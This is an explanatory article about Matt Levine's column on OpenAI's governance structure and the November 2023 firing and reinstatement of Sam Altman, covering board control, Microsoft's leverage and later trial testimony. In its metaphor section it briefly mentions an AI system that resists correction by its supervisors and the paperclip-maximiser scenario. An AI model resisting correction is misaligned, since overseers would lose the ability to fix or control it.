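# Matt Levine's "Who Controls OpenAI?": the November 2023 column and its diagram

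## OpenAI's structure and the firing of Sam Altman

Matt Levine published the column "Who Controls OpenAI?" on 20 November 2023, three days after the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Levine, a former lawyer and Goldman Sachs investment banker, writes about finance for Bloomberg Opinion. The column ran in his weekday newsletter, Money Stuff, which had about 300,000 subscribers at the start of 2024.

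In the week of Levine's column, it was not obvious who controlled OpenAI. A charity at the top of its structure had the legal right to run everything below it, but investors, above all Microsoft, had pledged billions of dollars to a business they did not govern. For his column, Levine marked up OpenAI's own chart of this arrangement.

### How a charity came to run a business

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. They also wanted someone other than Google to build it first, because Google, which had bought the leading laboratory DeepMind, answers to shareholders. OpenAI's articles of incorporation therefore commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to "the private gain of any person". OpenAI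 calls this its mission. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, counts $130.5 million in donations made on those terms.

That sum buys little data-centre capacity, and no donor was likely to cover the full cost. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, explained the difficulty in a Stanford eCorner talk, *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). He said it would be preferable in a sense for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until it had completed its mission, but the cost of computing for large neural networks had already pushed AI research out of universities and into companies.

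In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and people. The charity's board would control the new arm. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

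Investors also accepted a cap on their total returns, set as a multiple of the sum invested, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round, so an early backer who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake had earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit. A cap this high matters only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale, but OpenAI had that case in mind, because it expected AGI to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees.

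OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds, so the figure of 100 does not apply to everyone. The first round included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Fortune (2019) reported in July, around the time Microsoft pledged its first $1 billion, that Microsoft was not part of that round.

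### The chart in 2023

Four years later the structure had more layers. OpenAI LP is not on the 2023 chart because OpenAI had renamed it OpenAI OpCo, LLC that January, according to a court filing that Domdomegg quotes in *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*. The for-profit company on the chart is OpenAI Global, LLC. The journalist Megan Crouse describes the boxes in order in *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). The following table, based on her description, has separate columns for control and money.

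| Entity | Who controls it | Who owns or funds it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the charity | Its directors (the nonprofit board) | Nobody owns it; donors funded it |
| OpenAI GP LLC, a management company | OpenAI, Inc. | OpenAI, Inc. owns all of it |
| A holding company | OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI, Inc., employees and outside investors |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business | OpenAI GP LLC | The holding company (majority) and Microsoft (minority) |

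Every entry under control leads back up to the nonprofit board. Most of the names under ownership, Microsoft's included, appear nowhere under control.

The charity controlled the for-profit business through the small company in the second row, OpenAI GP LLC. The owners of a limited liability company can leave its management to a separate manager, whose powers they set out in a contract called the operating agreement. OpenAI made its charity the sole owner of the manager. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted OpenAI's website from June 2023, which said OpenAI GP LLC had "the power to control and govern the for-profit subsidiary". Investors were entitled to a share of the profits, but this gave them no say in who ran the company. They also couldn't vote out the charity's directors, because a charity of this kind has no shareholders.

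OpenAI warned investors in its operating agreement that the company's duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, had no obligation to try, and could put all its cash back into research. Investors could lose everything they had contributed. OpenAI advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Microsoft, which received this warning, went on to pledge as much as $13 billion.

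Microsoft's licences were also limited to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and the nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The directors could therefore, at least on paper, cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, from what might be the company's most valuable technology.

Altman had defended OpenAI's unusual structure before Congress in May 2023. He testified that it kept the company focused on its long-term mission, in part because the nonprofit had control, profits were capped and a majority of the board was independent. He also said that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. OpenAI kept this structure until October 2025, when it turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

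All of this concerns formal control, which is the legal power to direct a company and to appoint and remove the people who run it. Investors had almost none. *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported on the morning of 20 November that the venture capital firms had bought their shares through tender offers, which are organised purchases from existing holders, and that none had a board seat. The investment papers *Fortune* had reviewed also seemed to lack a "key man" clause, a common term that protects investors if a named executive leaves.

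Others had practical leverage, meaning they could make a decision fail by withholding money, computing power or labour. The chart did not show OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power. Mathews quoted a *Fortune* colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who had written the day before that OpenAI was "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

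Six people sat on the nonprofit board in mid-November. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority required four votes, so the three outsiders needed one insider, and Sutskever joined them.

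On Friday 17 November, around noon in San Francisco, the board fired Altman on a video call. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that a review had found he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in its responsibilities. The directors gave no examples, and the reasons behind the phrase are still disputed. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported, and three senior researchers left too.

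Microsoft learned of the firing moments before the public did. That day, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) pledged Microsoft's commitment to the partnership "and to Mira and the team".

Investors spent the weekend of 18 and 19 November trying to bring Altman back. By some accounts the board agreed in principle, but the talks then faltered. On Sunday Altman was at OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. That night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Murati, who had held the interim post for barely two days.

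Microsoft responded within hours. Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023) reports that Nadella announced late on Sunday night that the two men would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues". He also said he looked forward to working with Shear, so Microsoft would keep ties to both Altman and OpenAI.

By the morning of Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees were circulating an open letter to the board. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) printed its central passages. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to leave for the new Microsoft team unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors, every current director then resigned, and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. For the new seats, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive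 of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director. They also said Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for everyone who joined.

The number of signatures rose all day, and accounts of the episode differ mostly because they took the count at different hours:

- Windows Central (2023) had it above 500 at 9:36 in the morning, Eastern time. Sherwood News' *Control Alt delete* gave 505 out of roughly 700 employees. That total was too low, and against the later figure of 770 the share was about two thirds.
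- Engadget had it above 700 by 2:33 in the afternoon.
- By the end of the day it stood at 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to a Financial Times report that ran as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The letter's signers included Murati, whom the board had chosen on Friday to lead the company, and Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible. Murati posted on Monday morning that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the board's action.

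Levine's column appeared that Monday, when the outcome was still undecided. Shear was chief executive, and Altman had a job at Microsoft, though Engadget noted that the move might not be final. The three outside directors were refusing to back down, and a person close to the negotiations told the Financial Times that they were ready to test whether employees would really quit. Some of the venture investors were looking into legal action to force the board to act. Nadella said in broadcast interviews that he could not tell who would be running OpenAI on Tuesday morning, and that he would back Altman at either company. By then the board had used its legal power twice in three days, and the workforce had promised to leave because of it.

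Late on Tuesday, 21 November, in a statement that PBS quoted, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. He was back by Wednesday, five days after the firing. Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Of the four directors behind the firing, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The Mendocino Voice (2026), covering a later trial, reported that McCauley resigned after Altman's reinstatement, while OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes both McCauley and Toner as ousted. Nadella welcomed the new board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

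The employees did not get everything they had asked for. One of the old directors stayed, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat in the deal. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct. He rejoined the board only in March 2024, after the investigation had ended.

A week later, on 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the appointments in messages to the company, and Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit board the same day.

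## What the column and its diagram argued

This account of Levine's column relies on passages that other writers quoted or described. *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy*, a post from the same Monday in the technology newsletter The Tynan Files, reprinted his summary of the firing, which called the nonprofit board OpenAI's "ultimate decision maker". The newsletter added that Microsoft had committed more than $10 billion and had "apparently no power over the board's decisions". Levine's diagram showed both points.

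### The word "MONEY"

Tim O'Reilly and Peyton Joyce described the diagram about two weeks after the firing in *The big takeaways from the chaos at OpenAI* (2023), a newsletter from O'Reilly's publishing company. Levine had taken OpenAI's structure chart and written "MONEY" over Microsoft's stake in OpenAI Global, LLC, which OpenAI had labelled "minority owner". He then asked, "Is control of OpenAI indicated by the word 'controls,' or by the word 'MONEY'?"

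On the chart, "controls" means the legal power to direct the business below and choose who runs it. "Minority owner" means a narrower legal right to a share of the profits. In December 2023 OpenAI reworded its website to make clear that Microsoft had only an interest in profits. "MONEY" refers to how badly OpenAI needed Microsoft to keep paying, which OpenAI's chart did not show.

Ben Thompson gave a sense of that need in *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery on the same day as Levine's column. He noted that Microsoft had yet to hand over much of what it had promised, some of it as credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. The unpaid part matters most for Levine's question because Microsoft could not take back computing time that OpenAI had already used, but OpenAI still needed the next instalment. How freely Microsoft could have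 held it back would have depended on their contracts.

In a typical corporation, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, shareholders elect the directors, who then try to maximise value for those shareholders. Few people would think of writing "MONEY" on such a company's chart, because the people who put up the money are mostly the same people who choose the board, and both of Levine's words would apply to them.

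There are exceptions. Some founders hold shares with extra votes, which let them keep control of companies that other people largely paid for. Charitable foundations also own or control some large businesses, more often in Europe than in the United States. *Power, money and human nature*, a Strange Loop Canon essay from the week of the firing, lists Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Hershey's as companies with nonprofit boards, and concludes that OpenAI's structure did not doom it. But a business that funds itself from sales can ignore outside investors for a long time, while OpenAI still needed them. Its revenue was running at about $1.3 billion a year, and by the essay's account Altman was trying to raise more money when the board fired him.

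### The legal case for the board

If "controls" is the right answer to Levine's question, the argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. The nonprofit board answers to no shareholders.
2. Its duty is to the mission.
3. The investors knew this and agreed to it.
4. The board may therefore give up profit, or even close the business, if the mission requires it.

O'Reilly and Joyce start from Levine's point that on paper OpenAI answered to "humanity" and not to "investors". Nonprofit law supports him, because a charity has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that the directors still owe duties to the charity's purposes, but that typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, so humanity, the intended beneficiary, can't.

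That covers the charity, but Microsoft and the venture capital firms had put their money into the for-profit side, where one might expect the usual duties to investors to apply. The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC dealt with this by putting the mission ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring, regards this as a legally enforceable obligation. In its reading, OpenAI had used the agreement to change the default rules, so that the people running the business had a primary fiduciary duty to the charitable mission. (A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests, or a stated purpose, before one's own.)

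The investors clearly consented, since OpenAI had put its warnings in the agreement they signed. Their signatures settle what the board was allowed to do, but it is harder to know whether they ever expected the board to act on the warnings. In Read Max's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, Max Read imagined Microsoft's lawyers politely pointing out before the deal that "legally we have very little recourse if they decide to explode themselves". He also imagined Altman reassuring Nadella that the board would not be a problem, because three of its six members were OpenAI's own founders. Read invented both scenes and said he had no evidence of such a conversation, but they suggest how a careful investor could sign such an agreement and still not expect to suffer from it.

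The agreement clearly allowed the board to give up profit, because it freed the company from any duty to make one. Thompson, who thought the whole structure was a mistake, accepted this part of the argument. He wrote that if the directors believed Altman was not building AI for the benefit of humanity, they had the power to fire him, and that in doing so the board was "in fact doing its job".

### The investors' capped return

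Levine also imagined the board using its full power. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) posted the passage on his blog the same day. In Levine's story, the investors "wailed and gnashed their teeth", but they had agreed to the terms and "had no legal recourse". OpenAI's new chief executive and the nonprofit board "cut them a check for their capped return and said 'bye'", then went back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. Their carefully governed superintelligence solved all of humanity's problems, nobody needed Microsoft products, and capitalism ended.

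The story is a joke, but it follows the documents closely. The investors wail over the profits above their cap because the capped-profit rule gave them no claim to that money. Some first-round investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment, would already have been extremely rich. They have no legal recourse because the board has paid them everything it owed. If the board had sent the profits to the charity without paying them first, they would presumably have had a good claim under their contracts.

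Levine's ending also depends on OpenAI having already succeeded. By the time the board says goodbye, it can afford to pay everyone off and no longer needs their money, so Microsoft can't pressure it by withholding "MONEY". On 20 November 2023, OpenAI could not have bought out its backers from revenue of $1.3 billion a year, and it still needed Microsoft's data centres to run ChatGPT. The directors had the same legal rights as the board in the story, but they had to use them while OpenAI still depended on the people they were upsetting.

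### Closing the company

The right to close the business follows less directly from the agreement. The clauses on profit don't cover closure, so the directors would have had to rely on the mission, which the agreement defined as "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". Since a closed company can't develop AGI, the directors would have had to believe that humanity was more likely to get safe AGI without OpenAI than with it.

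This question came up during the crisis when, according to the employees' open letter, the directors told senior executives that letting OpenAI collapse "would be consistent with the mission". Mathew Ingram's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023) gave the presumed reasoning, which was that if OpenAI ceased to exist, nobody there could build a dangerous AI.

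The people who wrote the letter wanted the directors gone, so they had a motive to quote the remark in its most alarming form. But Sutskever, who was on the board, later gave a similar account under oath. He recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her saying so even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

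Toner's remark is hard to fault as a statement of principle. If a charity set up to make AGI safe treated its subsidiary's survival as an absolute requirement, its mission would come second to the business. Strange Loop Canon argued that the remark showed an "irreconcilable difference" between board and company, and compared the situation to putting Greta Thunberg on the board of Exxon. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because OpenAI's investors, unlike Exxon's shareholders, had signed an agreement that put the mission before profit.

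The same essay makes a better objection, that the board had the legal power to let OpenAI collapse but this would not have stopped its researchers from building the same systems elsewhere. If the staff walked out, the danger from OpenAI itself would fall, but they would take their knowledge to other companies. The work would continue in more places, under people who might care less about safety. Most of the staff were threatening to go to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology.

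### Fear of AI and fear of companies

Levine also guessed at why the board had acted. In the summary that The Tynan Files reprinted, he wrote that the directors had "apparently" felt Altman was commercialising products like ChatGPT too aggressively, and had worried that this raised the risk of a rogue AI that would "murder or enslave humanity". In a passage that O'Reilly and Joyce quoted, he allowed that literal fears of an AI apocalypse might have been at least part of the reason for the firing. He then called those fears "absolutely, a metaphor for Silicon Valley capitalism". He wrote that the board had seen "a CEO who was too focused on market share and profitability and expansion", and had decided to stop him.

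A standard example from the literature on AI risk helps explain the metaphor. Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns much of the observable universe into paperclips because nobody gave it a reason to value anything else. If the goal is growth instead of paperclips, the machine begins to resemble a certain kind of technology company. People set up the company for a good purpose, it becomes extremely good at expanding, and eventually nobody inside can stop the expansion.

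OpenAI fitted this description fairly well in 2023. ChatGPT had reached more than 100 million weekly users within a year of its release. Ingram quoted a passage from The Atlantic in which a source said that, with so many customers to serve, OpenAI "could no longer make a case for being an idealistic research lab".

Levine's guess about the directors' motives has held up less well. Shear, the interim chief executive, had already contradicted it when he took the job. According to Read's timeline, he posted that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without its support for selling OpenAI's models. But Shear was repeating what others had told him, and two days later he was reportedly threatening to leave unless the board gave him its reasons in writing.

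Toner gave first-hand evidence at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where she said there had been "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed at the same trial that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner was defending her own decision, but her account matches the board's original statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

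These reasons bear on who controlled OpenAI, because a part-time board relies largely on the chief executive to tell it what is going on in the company. The journalist Eric Newcomer reported at the time, in a column that Stratechery quoted, that some directors felt unable to oversee OpenAI because they could not believe what Altman told them. If they were right, the board had less control than the chart suggested even before Microsoft or the staff acted. Levine's metaphor fits this account better than his guess about motive does, since one of the main fears about advanced AI is that a system will resist correction by its supervisors.

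### From a question to a verdict

At least four newsletters and blogs mentioned the column within about two weeks. Willison and The Tynan Files quoted it on the day it appeared. After Altman's reinstatement, Read listed it as further reading, and O'Reilly and Joyce described the diagram around the start of December. People who write about technology noticed the column, but these mentions are little evidence of how many others read it.

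The later writers knew how the week had ended. O'Reilly and Joyce cited Levine for the point that OpenAI answered on paper to humanity, and in the same sentence wrote that the past two weeks had proved that "money always wins". That conclusion was theirs, not Levine's. When he published his column that Monday, Altman was out and the directors were refusing to resign, so anyone judging by results could have concluded that the board's formal control was prevailing.

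Guesses made that day were soon out of date. The Tynan Files suggested on Monday that Microsoft might end up owning AGI, but its author later added the note "Never mind" at the top of the post.

"Money always wins" is also a much broader claim than Levine's question. It generalizes from one week at one company, and it leaves out the employees, whose threat to leave did a great deal to bring Altman back. Levine's question, which offered a choice between two words, also left out the employees.

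## Did the board or the money control OpenAI?

On 17 November 2023, four directors fired OpenAI's chief executive without asking an investor's permission, which supports "controls" as the answer to Levine's question. OpenAI's new board later had the law firm WilmerHale review the decision. The firm found that the old board had acted "within its broad discretion", according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Even Ben Thompson, who thinks companies should be for-profit, granted in Stratechery that the directors were doing their job.

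David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave similar support at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that choosing and judging the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his evidence is fairly conventional.

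People who think the board controlled OpenAI can also account for Altman's return, since no court or shareholder vote reversed the firing. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports testimony from Bret Taylor, the new chair, that the outgoing board technically appointed its own successors. On paper, then, the old directors were in charge until they handed over, though their control was very limited if they could only choose how to give it up.

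### The case for money and staff

Thompson accepted the board's right to act but thought it had "no leverage", because OpenAI lacked the capital to be independent. In exchange for cloud computing credits, OpenAI had given Microsoft a perpetual licence to its pre-AGI technology, including the source code and the model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). Microsoft still needed people who could develop the technology further, and the firing made them available. Thompson wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0".

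Levine's claim that OpenAI lacked capital because it was a nonprofit is less convincing. A for-profit OpenAI would have needed the same computing power and would probably have paid for it by selling voting shares. Shareholders, rather than a threatened staff walkout, might then have forced out its directors.

Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, gave the directors credit for trying but thought they "never stood a chance" (*In AI, capital wins again*, The Jordan Times). In her view, OpenAI's warnings to investors did not deter Microsoft because it cared less about dividends than about OpenAI's products and the people developing them. She expected Microsoft to make the decisions from then on, since Altman owed it his job.

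Her banking example fits OpenAI's case better than her BlackRock example. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, promoted sustainable investing and then retreated from it, but that was a for-profit company changing its own policy. In banking, she argues, states have legal power over financial firms, but few reassert it because they fear that capital will flee. OpenAI's directors similarly had legal power over the company but risked losing its staff if they used it.

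*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a more detailed mechanism. Professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers its shareholders a high price. Even shareholders who dislike pollution can sell without feeling responsible for the outcome if they hold only a tiny fraction of the votes. Directors who want to keep control of the company anticipate this and adopt the dirtier, more profitable strategy themselves.

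OpenAI had closed off that route by giving its investors no votes. According to the chapter, this left it exposed to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also hold a large stake in future profits. They want profit as much as any shareholder, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

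The staff also had a lot of money at stake. After the firing, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. A share sale that closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Sutskever, who voted for the firing and then signed the staff letter, had a stake worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

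The chapter presents its account of the crisis as speculation, and employees had other reasons to sign. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman was at times deceptive and was "creating chaos", but that she still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Whether employees feared more for their shares or for their work makes little difference to the question of control, because the board faced the same resignations either way.

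Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to resign. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to find jobs separately or trust Altman to finance a new company, and some might have stayed. Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up the paperwork for a new venture by 18 November, the day after the firing.

OpenAI's collapse would have been a serious problem for Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into Windows and Office. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. Cutting off the servers would have hurt Microsoft too, while a job offer put pressure on the board and protected Microsoft if the board held out.

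### The case against the structure

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, blamed OpenAI's corporate structure. "The main takeaway is, don't have weird corporate structures", he told a conference in December 2023, adding that it "never ends well", according to Robison (2023), in *Box CEO Aaron Levie’s top takeaway from OpenAI meltdown*. Levie was thinking partly of the tens of thousands of products that relied on OpenAI. At the same conference Salman Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, said his team had gone to its most senior contacts at Microsoft to make sure its service would not be interrupted.

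Levie's one-liner has a good argument behind it. In a typical startup, large investors have seats on the board, so they hear about a plan to fire the chief executive and can vote on it. OpenAI gave investors and staff a huge stake in the business but no such say. When they objected, their main leverage was to leave or help others leave, so a dispute over one executive could threaten the whole company. Thompson made a related complaint when he called OpenAI "a fundamentally unstable entity to make deals with".

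"Never" is too strong, however. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research that found foundation-owned companies to be relatively profitable. The research also suggests that these companies resist commercial pressure better when the foundation's directors stay somewhat separate from the managers. Three of OpenAI's six directors worked for the business they were supposed to oversee, so OpenAI may have carried out a workable idea poorly.

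Levie's remedy also has a drawback. Shareholders would clearly have controlled a conventional OpenAI, and the founders had set up a charity to prevent that. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a different fix, a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. This might help where directors neglect safety, but it would have done little for OpenAI's directors in November 2023, who could make a decision but couldn't enforce it.

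### Removing Altman and keeping him out

The board fired Altman with four votes, effective immediately. To keep him out, it needed several hundred employees to go on working under another CEO, and it gave up within five days. Whether the board controlled OpenAI depends largely on whether a legal power counts as control when using it drives away the people the company needs.

The board could decide whether OpenAI survived, but it could not choose who would run the company if it did. The directors could have refused every demand and let the staff leave, and no investor had a vote to stop them. In that sense, the board arguably had control but was unwilling to accept the consequences of using it. The directors held their power for the sake of the mission, however, and Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue it. Leaving OpenAI empty while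 Microsoft ran a fully staffed laboratory would have been a poor way to make AI safe.

Every board depends on its staff to some extent, but a board can still have control even though all its employees might resign. How much it has depends on how likely they are to leave and how much damage that would do. At OpenAI, nearly everyone had signed a letter threatening to leave, another employer was waiting, and the company had little value without them. The board therefore had very little control over this decision, though it may have had real control over many others.

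Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors, perhaps the most important legal power the old board had left. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he thought the challenge was to stop OpenAI from blowing up, rather than safety. Microsoft had no legal right to a veto, so the outgoing directors could have ignored him, but he had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire workforce.

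A better-prepared board might have held out longer. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They also explained the firing badly. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about the specifics and called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. Altman said the board had told him little except that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

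The directors did have material they could have used. Sutskever recalled in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that they asked him for screenshots supporting his complaints. He assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In *OpenAI #16*, a post in his newsletter thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the investigation and added that Sutskever was afraid of Altman and sent the material as disappearing messages.

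Still, evidence alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Murati and Sutskever already knew firsthand what the board was complaining about, and both ended up supporting Altman's return because they feared for the company. Altman also fought back. Farrow and Marantz describe a "war room" at his house and more than twelve hours of phone calls a day, and McCauley testified that the directors heard he and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup".

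To hold out, the board would have had to deal with the fear that OpenAI would collapse. It could have lined up a successor the staff trusted and spoken to Nadella beforehand, although either step might have tipped off Altman. The Star also reported that Sutskever confirmed OpenAI held merger talks in 2023 with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. A merger might have supplied new managers and researchers, but it never happened. The board might well have won with Murati and Nadella on its side. But if it had to win over its largest supplier before it could replace the chief executive, it shared control with that supplier, even if it got its way.

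### Was the firing about AI safety?

Early press accounts described a fight over AI itself. The Atlantic, in a passage that Thompson quoted, reported a struggle between "two ideological extremes", one eager for rapid commercialisation and the other afraid that AI might threaten humanity. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who put Altman and Brockman on the commercial side and Sutskever and his allies on the nonprofit mission's side. The Atlantic drew its history of the rift from current and former employees, who could describe the factions but were less well placed to know why four directors had voted as they did.

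WilmerHale, which had much better access, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. It concluded that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the company's finances or how fast it was developing AI. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

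This review calls for caution. A committee of the new board hired the firm, and the deal that brought Altman back had created that board. OpenAI published only a summary, and no written report existed, according to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, called the review "mostly fake" and thought it had looked only for narrow evidence of possible crimes.

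Even so, some of the findings were awkward for the people who had commissioned them. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement about Altman's lack of candour accurately gave its reasons for firing him. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith". Both points suggest that the lawyers were not trying only to clear Altman.

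The former directors agree that trust was the problem, but they connect it to safety. McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she worried about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Shivon Zilis, an earlier director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". This was a complaint about candour over the release of a powerful AI system.

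All of these witnesses had some interest in the case. McCauley was defending her own decision, and she had reason to stress safety because her legal duty was to the mission. Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink. The verdict did not settle whom to believe. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late.

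IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow as saying that he and Marantz reviewed undisclosed internal memos and interviewed more than 100 people for their New Yorker investigation. They also used over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic. They found no "smoking gun" in Sutskever's memos or Amodei's notes, but they did find many smaller alleged deceptions by Altman, such as offering two people the same job or misleading colleagues about safety requirements. Sutskever concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

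The clearest link between the two complaints is an episode in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. According to the New Yorker, Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley learned of it from an employee as she left the meeting.

Sutskever's memos are good evidence of his own reasons, and the board could not have fired Altman without his vote. But we can't tell from them how much weight the other three directors gave to safety. Amodei's notes are useful evidence of Altman's earlier conduct but weak evidence about the firing, which happened three years after Amodei left to found a competitor.

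WilmerHale and the directors can both be right. The firing was not about safety in the sense that the board was not reacting to a particular dangerous product. But the board had stopped believing the chief executive, whom it relied on to tell it whether a product was dangerous. Directors who oversee a risky technology can reasonably call this a safety problem, although the directors of any company would want to fire a chief executive they couldn't believe.

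Levine's argument about control holds whether the board fired Altman over candour or over safety, because the staff would probably have threatened to leave in both cases. The evidence is harder to reconcile with Pistor's account, in which ethics fought capital and lost. She thought the directors had "apparently" acted on a conflict between Altman's ambitions and the mission. If they mainly believed that he was misleading them, they were only trying to replace a chief executive they didn't trust, which ordinary boards manage fairly often, and they failed. They had not yet tried to put safety ahead of profit.

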